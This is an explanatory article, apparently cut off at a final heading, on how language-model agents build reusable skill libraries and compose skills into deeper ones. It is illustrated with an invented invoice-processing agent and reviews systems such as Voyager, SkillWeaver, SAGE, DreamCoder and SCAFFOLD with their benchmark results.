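# How language-model agents build new skills on top of learned ones

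## What is a learned skill, and what does it mean to build on one?

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude, to carry out tasks that take several steps. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model receives an observation, reasons about it, picks an action, and receives a new observation that reflects what the action did. The harness is the software around the model that runs the loop and gives the model tools and memory. An atomic action is the smallest move available in the loop. It may be a single tool call, such as a database query, or a single action in an environment, such as a mouse click.

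An agent with only atomic actions has to work out every task from scratch. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey), give the example of a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of bug a hundred times and approaches the next one as if it were new. What the agent worked out disappeared with its context window, the text that the model can take in at one time. A skill is meant to prevent that loss by giving the agent a learned procedure it can reuse on new inputs. A skill library is a store outside the model where the agent adds and retrieves skills. Once an agent can store procedures, it can in principle store procedures that use other stored procedures, much as programmers write functions that call older functions.

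Take an invented agent in an accounts department, with three skills in its library:

```
read_invoice(file)       returns supplier, date, amount and currency
match_invoice(file)      calls read_invoice, then finds the order
monthly_report(folder)   calls match_invoice for every invoice
```

Opening a file and querying the order database are atomic actions here. The method for finding the amount on a page is in read_invoice, two layers below monthly_report, and monthly_report works only if that method is correct.

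Jiang and colleagues distinguish skills from tools, plans and episodic memories. In their account, a tool is a single operation with a fixed interface and no decisions inside it, a plan serves only one task, and an episodic memory records what happened without prescribing what to do. Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, separates tools from skills by their history. The same Python function is a tool if a developer supplied it, and a skill if the agent proposed it, tested it and can revise it later. People also use "skill" more loosely, to include a file that a person wrote and the agent only loads. Curated skills are those that people wrote or edited, and self-generated skills are those that the agent or model wrote for itself.

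### What another skill can do with it

Li surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from 2026, and found that they use the word "skill" for six different things: executable programs, short lessons in plain language, packages built around a file named SKILL.md, trained model weights, records of past episodes, and labels for what an agent can supposedly do. Li treats the last two as borderline because a record of an episode may contain nothing an agent can invoke, and a label has no content to edit or test.

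Li compares the forms by whether a machine can execute them, whether someone can edit them without retraining, whether they work with a different model, and whether a person can inspect them. For building on a skill, the important difference is how another skill can use it.

| Form | What another skill can do with it | read_invoice in this form |
|---|---|---|
| Code function | Call it: pass in a file, get a result back | A Python function that returns four fields |
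| Written instructions | Have the model read them and act on them | A page explaining where suppliers print the total and which date counts |
| Workflow graph | Call it if a program runs the graph; otherwise have the model read it | Boxes for "open file", "extract text" and "find total", with arrows between them |
| Weights or adapter | Only be influenced by it | A model with extra training on labelled invoices |

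Code is the easiest form of skill to build on. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, stores its skills this way. Jiang and colleagues say the main advantage of code is that it is deterministic. The same inputs give the same outputs, so ordinary software tests apply. The drawback is brittleness, because a function can stop working when a website or programming interface it depends on changes.

Written instructions are more flexible, but the model has to interpret them again on every run. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a library of 163 skills for research agents, notes that when a skill consists only of documentation, the output is only as reliable as the code the agent generates from it. If read_invoice were a set of written instructions, the model might return the date as 03/12 on one run and as 3 December on the next, and match_invoice would have to handle both formats.

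Workflows lie between natural language and code. Jiang and colleagues place tool macros, a close relative of workflows, there too. A tool macro is a structured sequence of tool calls with parameters, more constrained than free-form code but more expressive than a single tool call.

An unusual form of skill is the adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes how a model behaves. Li describes such skills as executable only through a compatible base model and not open to inspection, so testing them means watching what the model does. The harness can load an adapter before a task, and match_invoice may then work better. But nobody can find the rule for currencies by reading the adapter, and match_invoice can't call that rule on its own.

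### Sequence, call, rewrite

People use "building on a skill" for at least three operations, and they leave different things behind in the library.

The loosest way to build on a skill is to run it in sequence with others. The agent runs read_invoice, looks at the result, and then runs another skill that converts the amount into euros. Neither skill refers to the other, and only the agent decides the order. Unless the agent saves the sequence as a new skill, the combination is lost when the task ends.

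One skill can also call another, as match_invoice calls read_invoice. This makes match_invoice a dependant of read_invoice, meaning a skill that calls or relies on it. Any change to read_invoice, whether it fixes an error or introduces one, affects match_invoice the next time it runs.

The agent can also rewrite old skills into a new one. If it has a read_receipt skill that shares most of its steps with read_invoice, for example, it could replace both with a single read_document skill. DreamCoder, an earlier program-writing system, turned pieces shared among its past solutions into new functions. The agent could also copy the body of read_invoice into match_invoice instead of calling read_invoice, but later corrections to the original would not reach the copy.

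From here on, composition means combining skills, either in sequence or by having one call another, to do something that none of them does alone. Li makes similar distinctions in a list of ten operations on a skill library. COMPOSE chains skills into a composite, MERGE combines skills, and REWRITE changes the body of a skill and possibly its interface. Almost no system in Li's survey supports all ten, and the simplest only add new skills or refine existing ones. An agent's library can therefore grow without the agent ever building one skill on another.

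Nesting depth measures how many layers of skills a skill contains:

- depth(s) = 1, if s uses only atomic actions;
- depth(s) = 1 + the largest depth among the skills that s uses, otherwise.

So read_invoice has depth 1, match_invoice has depth 2 and monthly_report has depth 3. Depth is undefined for a skill that calls itself, directly or through other skills. In a flat library, no skill can call another, so every skill has depth 1.

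Depth describes how the library is organised, so a deep library doesn't prove that the agent is capable. A skill that runs forty database queries in a row still has depth 1, and monthly_report has depth 3 whether the folder holds two invoices or two thousand. Pasting read_invoice into match_invoice lowers the depth of match_invoice to 1 without changing what it does.

### The options framework

The idea of assembling behaviour from larger units is much older than language models. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards which action to take in which state, the standard reference is Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*. The conventional theory had the agent choose one action per time step, with no notion of a course of action that goes on for a while. They added one and named it an option. It has three parts:

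- a start condition I, the set of states in which the option is available;
- a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state while the option runs;
- a stopping condition β, which gives the probability of ending in each state.

For example, an option for opening a door is available where there is a door. Its policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it, and the option stops once the door has opened.

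Options were designed to behave as much like actions as possible. An atomic action is an option that always lasts one step, so a policy can choose single actions and longer options in the same way. Given two options a and b, the composed option ab runs a until it stops and then runs b, but b does not run if a stops in a state outside b's start condition. In the accounts office, if read_invoice ends without finding an amount, the next skill may be unable to start. Options can also select other options, which gives the layered case.

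The current state is enough to determine the probabilities of the next action for a simple option, but generally not for the composed option ab, because in the same state the agent may take one action while a is running and another while b is. The choice then depends on what has happened since ab began. For example, when an invoice is open on the screen, the right next step depends on whether the agent is still reading it or already checking it against an order.

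Jiang and colleagues adapt the scheme to language-model agents. Their skill has four parts, S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C corresponds to Sutton's start condition and T to the stopping condition. R, which is new, is a callable interface with a name, parameters and a return type. At each step the policy π picks either an atomic action or another skill from the library, which allows skills to be nested. They explain that the calling skill has no way to determine when to resume if T is missing, and that a program needs R to call the skill at all.

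Li extends the tuple for libraries that change over time, adding fields for how someone can edit the skill, what test it can pass before entering the library, and which earlier version it replaces. The 1999 framework didn't need these fields because an option is a policy for acting in an environment, whereas most skills in today's libraries are files that a person or an agent can open, edit and share.

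### SKILL.md and what its adoption measures

The best-known format for such files is Agent Skills. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, launched it in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. According to the Agent Skills home page, a skill is a folder with one required file, SKILL.md, which contains a name, a description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts, reference documents and templates.

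Agents load a skill in three stages, so that a large library does not fill the context window:

1. Discovery. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of every skill, which the Agent Skills specification puts at about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one).
2. Activation. When a task matches a description, the agent reads the full SKILL.md file. The specification recommends fewer than 5,000 tokens.
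3. Execution. The agent follows the instructions, and opens further files or runs scripts only as it needs them.

Nigam and Saboo (2026), in *Developer's Guide to Building ADK Agents with Skills*, calculate that an agent with ten skills in Google's agent kit starts each call with roughly 1,000 tokens of descriptions, whereas a single prompt containing all the instructions would take about 10,000. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* illustrates the last stage with a PDF skill. Claude opens a separate file on form-filling only when there is a form to fill. It can also run a bundled Python script to extract the form fields, without reading either the script or the PDF into its context.

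One folder can thus hold both instructions to read and code to call, but most published folders hold only instructions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) examined 31,132 skills from two public registries and classified 88.5% as instructions without scripts. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) found executable code in 13.6% of the software-engineering skills it studied, and *From Registry to Repository* (2026) found a scripts folder in 14.4% of skills from centralised collections and 8.4% of those kept for personal use. Scripts can be much more common in individual collections, such as *Scientific Agent Skills*, where 105 of the 163 skills come with files in a scripts folder.

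The format also offers little direct support for one skill calling another. The specification defines six header fields (name, description, license, compatibility, metadata and a list of permitted tools), and none is reserved for naming other skills that a skill needs. An author can write "use read-invoice first" in the instructions or list prerequisites in the free-form metadata, but running the required skill then depends on the model following the instruction or a particular product using the list.

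Adoption has still been fast. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic donated the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body it had co-founded with Block and OpenAI. In the foundation's announcement, *Agent Skills*, Jones reported support from more than 70 agent platforms, over 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) gives the same figures. The count of published skills comes from one registry, skills.sh. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026), a study of dependencies among published skills, reports that another registry, SkillsMP, which indexes public skill files on GitHub, already listed 1,640,440 in June.

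These numbers are good evidence that people find the format useful for passing on instructions, but not that agents learn skills in layers. Jones writes that the expertise in a skill comes from people, and the announcement's examples are of employees who write down how their team reviews code or responds to incidents. Agents do write some skills. Nigam and Saboo show a "skill factory", a skill that tells an agent how to produce new SKILL.md files, though they recommend that a person review the result. The adoption figures do not separate such files from the rest, so the share that agents wrote is unknown. Installation counts also do not show whether an agent ever used a skill, let alone built another on top of it.

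## How does an agent learn a skill and decide to keep it?

An agent that writes its own skills usually starts by attempting a task and recording its actions. It extracts the part that could be reused and replaces task-specific values with parameters. It then tests this candidate skill, writes a description of it and stores it in the library. Jiang and colleagues distinguish practice, which makes a procedure more reliable through repeated attempts, from distillation, which changes its form, for example from a long record of actions into a short function. A function distilled from one lucky run can look tidy and still be unreliable, so the agent also needs an admission check, a test that a candidate must pass before it enters the library.

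### From one recorded run to read_invoice

Suppose the accounts agent has an empty library, and someone asks it for the details of a single invoice. Its record of the run might look like this:

```
open_file("inbox/halden_0417.pdf")   -> text of the invoice
find(text, "Invoice total")          -> no match
find(text, "Total due")              -> "Total due: EUR 1,240.00"
find(text, "Invoice date")           -> "Invoice date: 12/03/2026"
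first_line(text)                     -> "Halden Paper"
answer("Halden Paper", "2026-03-12", 1240.00, "EUR")
```

The agent can drop the failed search for "Invoice total", and the final answer belongs to this task alone. The other four lines are the reusable part. Copied exactly, they would read the same Halden invoice forever, so the agent has to decide what to do with each value. A first attempt might be:

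```
def read_invoice(file):
    text = open_file(file)
    supplier = first_line(text)
    date = day_first(find(text, "Invoice date"))
    amount = number(find(text, "Total due"))
    return supplier, date, amount, "EUR"
```

Here day_first and number are small text-handling tools that come with the harness, so the skill has depth 1. The file path has become a parameter, and the function now reads the supplier's name from the page. But "EUR" is left over from the original run. On an invoice for 900 US dollars, the function would return 900 euros without any sign of trouble. The repair is to take the currency from the same line as the amount:

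```
    total = find(text, "Total due")
    return supplier, date, number(total), currency_code(total)
```

The function still assumes that every invoice has the label "Total due" and writes dates with the day before the month. Both assumptions hold for Halden Paper's invoices, but the agent can't tell from a single recording whether they hold for other suppliers. To find out, it needs either an invoice from another supplier or some general knowledge of invoices.

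Developers deal with this problem largely through instructions in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) presents SAGE, a method for training agents that write skills as Python functions. SAGE's prompt instructs the model to prefer a general name such as spotify_get_songs_by_genre to get_pop_songs, and to use parameters instead of fixed values such as an email address. It also requires each function to do more than wrap a single call and forbids skills from calling one another, so the library is flat.

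On websites, even a button's label can contain a value that will change. In *SkillWeaver*, Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a button marked "See reviews (194)". They prompt the model to match the words and allow any number in the brackets.

SkillWeaver writes a function from the full record of a successful attempt. In SAGE, the agent writes a function during the task and calls it immediately. Wang and colleagues chose this design because a separate writing step would lengthen a context that may already be close to the model's limit, and because separating the task from skill writing could make training less effective.

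### Voyager

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) already had most of this loop. It connected GPT-4 to Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. It did not change the model's weights, so everything the agent learned had to go into its prompts or its library.

GPT-4 both chooses the tasks and attempts them. The prompt for this automatic curriculum includes the goal of discovering as many different things as possible, a requirement that the next task not be too hard, and a list of the agent's belongings, surroundings, and earlier successes and failures. For example, an agent in a desert should learn to harvest sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

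GPT-4 then writes a program for the task. The harness runs it and returns any error messages and feedback from the game, such as a note that the agent needs seven more iron ingots. A separate GPT-4 instance acts as a critic. It receives the task and the agent's current state, judges whether the program succeeded, and suggests what to do if it didn't. If the agent is still stuck after four rounds, it requests another task from the curriculum.

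Once the critic approves a program, GPT-3.5 writes a description of it. The agent stores the program in its library under an embedding of that description, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, the agent retrieves the five skills whose descriptions best match its plan and the feedback from the game, and puts them in GPT-4's prompt. The prompt also includes an instruction to make the new function generic, because later functions will build on it.

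Wang and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The agent discovered 93% fewer different items with a random curriculum and 73% fewer without the critic. It found 5.7 times as many items when GPT-4 wrote the code as when GPT-3.5 did. Without the skill library, its discoveries tended to level off in the later stages.

Other tests measure the library's contribution more precisely. The table shows the average number of prompting rounds the agent needed, with the number of successful runs in brackets. For the tool tasks, the agent started from nothing. For the other tasks, it entered a new world with no items, either with or without the library from its earlier exploration.

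| Task | With library | Without library |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden tool | 6 (3 of 3) | 7 (3 of 3) |
| Stone tool | 11 (3 of 3) | 9 (3 of 3) |
| Iron tool | 21 (3 of 3) | 29 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond tool | 102 (1 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| New world: diamond pickaxe | 19 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) |
| New world: golden sword | 18 (3 of 3) | 30 (3 of 3) |
| New world: lava bucket | 21 (3 of 3) | 27 (3 of 3) |
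| New world: compass | 18 (3 of 3) | 26 (3 of 3) |

The differences up to iron tools are small compared with the variation between runs, and only one run reached diamond. The new-world tasks are better evidence because they test reuse. The library reduced the number of rounds on these tasks by 22% to 47%. But the agent succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without a library, so the library mostly saved time on tasks that GPT-4 could already work out. AutoGPT, an older agent program, solved none of the new-world tasks by itself but succeeded in 4 of 12 attempts with Voyager's library.

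The paper's most striking result is that Voyager reached wooden tools 15.3 times faster than AutoGPT. Besides having no skill library, AutoGPT also lacked a curriculum and a critic, so the figure does not measure the value of stored skills.

### Practice before storage in SkillWeaver

A Voyager program can enter the library after a single success. SkillWeaver, a 2025 web agent (not the 2026 system of the same name), adds a testing and debugging stage. Zheng and colleagues ran the agent on GPT-4o for 160 iterations per website. In each iteration, it either attempted a new skill or tested one it already had.

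The model first looks at a page and lists shortcuts that a visitor might want, such as identifying a pill from its imprint and colour. It rates each shortcut for usefulness and for the number of clicks and typing actions involved, and chooses the one with the highest total. The agent then attempts the task until a language model judges that it has succeeded. The model writes a Python function from the record of that attempt, and a program scans the code for common mistakes.

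The agent next tests the function. If the function needs no input beyond the web page, the agent runs it. Otherwise, the model makes up test inputs. The function's documentation includes a log of earlier runs, which can help the agent correct the function. For example, the pill finder's log records that the instruction to click "Search" matched several elements on the page, and that the agent then made the instruction more specific.

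On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on simulated websites, the skills raised GPT-4o's success rate from 22.6% to 29.8%. Skills written by GPT-4o also raised the success rate of the weaker GPT-4o-mini from 9.2% to 14.1%. On 57 tasks across four live websites, GPT-4o's rate rose from 40.2% to 56.2%, a gain of about nine tasks. The agent learned the skills on practice tasks it had proposed itself, so these gains come from using them on other tasks. However, the baseline agent had not explored the sites, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from storing functions and how much from having visited the sites before.

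Some SkillWeaver functions also call others. One that filters search results calls a function to close a pop-up, then two more to narrow the search, so its depth is at least 2. A sound function can still fail in use. When a task asked for chocolate chip cookie recipes without nuts, GPT-4o chose a suitable search function but passed it "chocolate chip, -nuts", and the search found nothing.

### What admission checks miss

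The first draft of read_invoice, which always returns "EUR", is a useful test case for comparing admission checks.

| Check | What it can miss | Would it catch the fixed "EUR"? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgement | Mistakes the model doesn't recognise | Only if the model notices the fixed value |
| Execution without an error | Wrong answers | No |
| Unit tests | Inputs that no test covers | Only if a test uses another currency |
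| Success on the original task | Values copied from that task | No |
| Success on fresh tasks | Rare inputs | Only if a fresh invoice uses another currency |

Voyager relies on a model to judge its programs, and this critic sometimes rejects good ones. Wang and colleagues report that it could fail to recognise spider string in the agent's inventory as evidence of beating a spider. These mistakes waste some effort, but accepting a bad skill can affect every later task that uses it. The 73% drop without the critic suggests that an imperfect critic is much better than none. The drop doesn't measure the effect of the admission check alone, though, because the critic also suggests corrections and decides when the agent should move on.

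SAGE saves a function if it runs without an error. This check takes little compute and doesn't require a known correct answer, but it only filters out code that crashes.

Unit tests compare a function's output with a known correct answer, which somebody has to supply. In SkillWeaver, the model makes up the test inputs, but judging the outcome still depends on feedback from the website and another model. When one model writes both the function and its tests, the tests may share the function's mistakes. If the model has only seen the Halden invoice, for example, it may well assume euros in both.

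*SkillClaw* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests changes to skills that many users share. Each night, the system runs the old and new versions of a skill on relevant tasks from that day's logs, and a model (Qwen3-Max in the experiment) compares the results. The new version replaces the old one only if it does better. The paper concludes that the deployed library does not get worse over time. This is too strong, because the test tasks come from the same logs that prompted the change, so an update can pass the test and still fail on later tasks. The judging model can also make mistakes.

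Fresh tasks come closest to testing what a skill is for, but it may take many of them to expose a fault. If a skill fails on invoices in currencies other than the euro, and one invoice in ten is in such a currency, the chance that n randomly chosen invoices all miss the fault is 0.9ⁿ. The chance is 59% with five invoices and still 12% with twenty. It falls below 5% only with 29 invoices, and a rarer currency would require more. An agent can also keep checking a skill after admitting it, as SkillWeaver does with its usage logs.

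### Training a model to write and use skills

A model that is given instructions for using a skill library, but isn't trained to use it, may use it badly. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated versions of apps such as Spotify and Gmail. Without that training, the model completed 30.7% of tasks with stored skills and 34.7% with an empty library.

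Reinforcement learning can change the model's weights so that it writes and uses skills better. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times, scores the attempts, and makes the above-average ones more likely. But if the score covers only the current task, training does not reward the model for writing a function that would help with the next one.

SAGE therefore trains on pairs of similar tasks. The agent starts the earlier task with an empty library, and any skills it saves are available in the later task. Let r₁ and r₂ be the ordinary scores for the two tasks, from 0 to 1. The rewards are:

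- R₁ = r₁ + 1 if both tasks succeed completely and the later one uses a skill from the earlier one, otherwise R₁ = r₁;
- R₂ = r₂ + 1 if the later task succeeds completely and uses such a skill, otherwise R₂ = r₂.

If both tasks succeed and the agent reuses a skill, each task earns 2 points. If both succeed without reuse, each earns 1. Writing a skill that goes unused earns no extra points. The agent loses 1 point if it gives up without writing any code.

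Before this stage, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,129 examples of Claude 3.5 Sonnet working with a skill library. They then tested it on 56 scenarios of three similar tasks each, for a total of 168 tasks. By default, the agent could retrieve only skills from the same scenario.

| Training and test | Tasks completed | Scenarios with all three tasks completed | Average steps | Average tokens written |
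|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| GRPO after Claude's examples, no library | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |
| SAGE, tested with its library | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |

The two SAGE rows use the same trained model, so the difference between them comes from the library of stored skills. The library adds only 0.6 percentage points to the share of tasks completed, but 5.9 points to the share of scenarios with no failures, or about three scenarios out of 56. Almost as many tasks fail with the library, so the failures must be concentrated in fewer scenarios. We would expect this if similar tasks share functions and so tend to succeed or fail together, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation.

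Wang and colleagues also report that SAGE writes 59% fewer tokens than GRPO, but the GRPO model in that comparison had not been trained on Claude's examples. The GRPO model that had been trained on them wrote fewer tokens than SAGE. SAGE took 0.7 fewer steps than this second model, compared with 4.3 fewer than the first.

The extra reward seems to help. The agent completed all three tasks in 60.7% of scenarios with it, and in 55.4% with the same pairs of tasks but only the ordinary scores. The extra reward made the agent use skills more often, while its success rate when it used them stayed about the same.

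A pair of transcripts shows how a more general skill can be reused. The first task is to message parents and siblings who don't have an account with Venmo, a payment app, and the second is to message siblings and roommates. The model trained only on Claude's examples wrote get_family_members_without_venmo for the first task. That function doesn't cover roommates, so the model had to write another for the second task. The SAGE model wrote phone_get_contacts_by_relationships, which works for both groups, and completed the second task using the five functions it had written for the first.

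*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stores skills as written instructions instead of code, and a model other than the agent writes them. OpenAI's o3 turns records of successful and failed attempts by the agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, into short pieces of advice, such as securing the first object before searching for the second. Qwen first learns from o3's demonstrations of how to use this advice, then trains with GRPO. Its reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, with no bonus for using a skill. During training, o3 analyzes failures in the types of task where Qwen does badly and proposes new skills, which expanded the library from 55 skills to 100. The paper describes no separate test that new skills must pass before they are added.

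On ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, SkillRL reached 89.9%, compared with 77.6% for GRPO alone. Xia and colleagues attribute the whole difference to the skills, although their model had also learned from o3's demonstrations and the GRPO model had not. Without those demonstrations, SkillRL reached only 65.2%, below GRPO alone. Adding new skills during training accounts for a smaller part of the result, since SkillRL still reached 84.4% with a fixed skill library.

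*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, argues that rewards for completing tasks cannot show whether the skills or the model improved. Testing SAGE with an empty library partly answers this objection. The closest test of SkillRL replaces its skills with raw records of past attempts, which lowers its ALFWorld score to 61.7%. Those records are long and full of irrelevant steps that may hinder the model, so this result does not show how well the trained model would do with no library.

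## How does an agent make a new skill out of stored ones?

An agent has to store something new to keep a combination of skills after a task ends. It can write a function that calls older ones, extract a fragment that several skills share, merge or recombine parts of related skills, or plan its next skill from the situations it can already reach.

| Method | What the agent stores | Example from the accounts office |
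|---|---|---|
| Calling | A function that calls stored skills | monthly_report, which calls match_invoice |
| Compression | A fragment that several skills had in common | find_total, taken out of read_invoice and read_receipt |
| Merging or recombining | One skill made from parts of others | read_document, which replaces read_invoice and read_receipt |
| Planning from reachable states | A skill that starts where existing skills leave off | pay_invoice, which can start once match_invoice has found the order |

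Calling takes the least work. If match_invoice already exists, the agent can write monthly_report in a few lines:

```
def monthly_report(folder):
    rows = []
    for file in list_files(folder):
        rows.append(match_invoice(file))
    return make_table(rows)
```

The agent needs to know what match_invoice takes and returns, but not how it finds the amount on a page. This works only if the part it needs is already a separate skill. If the code that finds the total is inside read_invoice, another skill can't use it without running the rest of read_invoice too.

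### Compression

Suppose the same 12-token fragment appears in several skills. The agent could move it into a separate skill, with a definition of 14 tokens (the fragment plus a name and a parameter), and replace each copy with a 3-token call.

| Uses | Tokens if written out each time | Tokens with one definition and calls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 14 + 3 = 17 |
| 2 | 24 | 14 + 6 = 20 |
| 5 | 60 | 14 + 15 = 29 |

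Extracting a fragment that is used only once makes the code longer. With n uses, extraction saves tokens if 14 + 3n < 12n, which means n must be greater than 14/9 (about 1.6), so two uses are enough.

This is an application of the minimum-description-length criterion. The agent looks for the library L that minimises

length(L) + the sum of length(p, rewritten using L) over all past programs p.

The first term prevents the agent from storing every past solution whole and reducing each program to a single call. The second term is needed because an empty library would score best on the first term alone.

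Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, applied this criterion to a system that writes small programs from examples. DreamCoder is not a language-model agent. It searches through possible programs, and a neural network suggests which ones to try first. The system repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve its training tasks.
2. It compresses the solutions, adding shared fragments to the library until no further addition shortens the total.
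3. It trains the network on past solutions and on practice problems generated from random programs in the library.

The compression phase can find similarities that a search for repeated text would miss. For example, one program might double every number in a list while another subtracts one from each. DreamCoder searches about 10¹⁴ equivalent ways of rewriting such programs, using a data structure that represents them compactly. It finds that both programs apply some operation to each element, and stores that pattern as a function that programmers call map.

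Later rounds compress programs that already use library functions, so new functions can build on earlier ones. In one run on list problems, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filter to find the largest element, and used that to find the nth largest. Finally, it sorted lists by taking the nth largest element for each n in turn. This sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in under ten minutes. The same program written with only the starting functions has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take over 10⁷² years.

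Shorter programs are easier to find because the difficulty of the search is roughly breadth^depth, where breadth is the number of plausible functions at each step and depth is the length of the program. With ten functions, there are 10⁸ possible sequences of eight calls. Adding two functions that shorten the solution to four calls reduces this to 12⁴, or about 21,000. A function that never shortens a solution makes the search harder because it only adds to the breadth.

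On 108 text-editing problems, DreamCoder solved 3.7% within ten minutes before learning and 79.6% afterwards. The trained network accounts for some of that improvement. Ellis and colleagues also found that DreamCoder solved more held-out tasks than versions that stored whole solutions without compressing them. Library depth had a correlation of 0.79 with tasks solved, but this doesn't show that depth was the cause, because the network also improves as libraries get deeper during training.

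Compression doesn't check whether a skill is correct. If five skills contain a fragment that always returns "EUR", extracting it still cuts 60 tokens to 29. The faulty version may score better than a correct one, because a fixed "EUR" takes fewer tokens than code that reads the currency from the page. DreamCoder requires a program to fit all the examples for its task, but such a program can still fail on a new input.

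### SCAFFOLD

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD*, combine calling and compression in a web agent. The agent runs on Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a small open model that can read screenshots, while the August 2024 version of GPT-4o writes the skills. The system goes through five rounds of learning, each with these steps:

1. The agent attempts tasks with its current library, and a checker keeps the successful runs.
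2. The system groups runs with similar instructions. GPT-4o compares at least two runs from a group and turns the values that differ into parameters.
3. GPT-4o writes the new skill, which can call any skill from an earlier round as well as atomic actions.
4. Every second round, the system compacts the library.
5. The system fine-tunes Qwen on the successful runs, a step called distillation.

Comparing several runs helps GPT-4o avoid leftovers such as the fixed "EUR", but only if the runs differ in that detail. Two invoices from Halden Paper would not help, because both would use the same currency. A new skill also has to work on a held-out run from its group. However, according to the paper, GPT-4o reads every run in the group, so it is unclear which runs are left for this test when the group is small.

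SCAFFOLD measures depth with the formula given earlier and sets no maximum depth, but a skill can have at most 30 lines and cannot create a cycle of calls. If read_invoice could call monthly_report, which calls match_invoice, which calls read_invoice, the calls might never end.

He et al. trace how a skill for a shopping site is built up in layers. In the first round, the agent gains click_text and type_in_field. In the second, it gains search_and_filter, which has depth 2. In the third, it gains checkout_cheapest_in_category, which calls all three earlier skills and so has depth 3. In the fourth, it gains restock_pantry, which calls the checkout skill in a loop and has depth 4. The bottom layer does little, since click_text only finds text on the page and clicks it. If the harness supplied click_text and type_in_field as atomic actions, every skill above them would be one layer shallower.

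#### Compaction and distillation

Compaction applies the description-length criterion to the library and the record of successful runs. It makes three kinds of edit:

- Merge: if two skills behave alike in tests, keep the shorter one and redirect calls to it.
- Refactor: if the same sequence of at least three actions appears in at least three skills, turn it into a new skill that they all call.
- Prune: remove skills that no recent run has used, unless another skill calls them.

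The system accepts an edit only if it shortens the total description and doesn't lower the success rate on a set of validation tasks. The validation tasks matter because two skills count as alike if they produce the same result at least 90% of the time, so skills that sometimes differ can be merged. Suppose one invoice in ten is not in euros, and the library has two versions of read_invoice, one that always assumes euros and one that doesn't. The two agree on 90% of invoices, so they could qualify for a merge, which would keep the shorter, faulty version. The validation tasks would prevent this only if they included an invoice in another currency.

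Distillation then trains Qwen on successful runs that are labelled with the skills the agent used. It also trains the model to predict which skill comes next. SCAFFOLD therefore improves both the library and the model's weights, which makes its results harder to interpret.

#### Results

He and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD on WebArena, VisualWebArena (910 tasks that require understanding images), and Online-Mind2Web, which uses live websites. For Online-Mind2Web, they had the agent learn from sites in nine domains, then tested it on three others, including travel and government services. The paper describes no such split for the other two benchmarks, so the Online-Mind2Web results are the clearest evidence of reuse.

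The comparison includes AgentOccam, a web agent with no stored experience, and Agent Workflow Memory, which stores written workflows. All methods in the table use the same Qwen model, and the figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Method | WebArena | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 16.8 | 12.4 | 18.1 |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 24.3 | 18.7 | 23.6 |
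| SkillWeaver | 29.1 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| SkillRL | 31.6 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| SCAFFOLD | 42.7 | 36.3 | 43.5 |

SCAFFOLD beats SkillRL, the strongest alternative, by 11.1 to 17.2 percentage points. To find out why, He and colleagues removed one part at a time and repeated the WebArena test:

| Version of SCAFFOLD | WebArena |
|---|---|
| Full system | 42.7 |
| No compaction | 39.6 |
| No held-out test for new skills | 39.0 |
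| Skills written from single runs | 38.1 |
| Skills cannot call other skills | 36.4 |
| No distillation | 34.7 |

Nesting seems to add 6.3 points in this table, but it added only 2.1 points, from 31.9% to 34.0%, when He and colleagues started from SkillWeaver and added the parts one by one. They added nesting before distillation in that test, so nesting may help more when the model also learns when to use the nested skills. Some of SkillWeaver's functions already call others, so it isn't an entirely flat starting point, although the SCAFFOLD paper describes it as one.

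Another comparison separates the effects of the library and the fine-tuning. Repeated fine-tuning without a library reached 30.4%, the library without fine-tuning reached 34.7%, and the two together reached 42.7%.

The average depth of the skills rose from 1.05 after the first round to 2.71 after the fifth, and the deepest skill had depth 5. By then the library held 181 skills, compared with about 470 without compaction. The agent had used 64% of them in at least two tasks, compared with about 21% without compaction. SCAFFOLD's success rate was still rising in the fifth round, while SkillWeaver's had levelled off after about two rounds and SkillRL's after three. Greater depth may have contributed to the continued rise, but the model's weights were also changing in every round.

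### Merging and recombining

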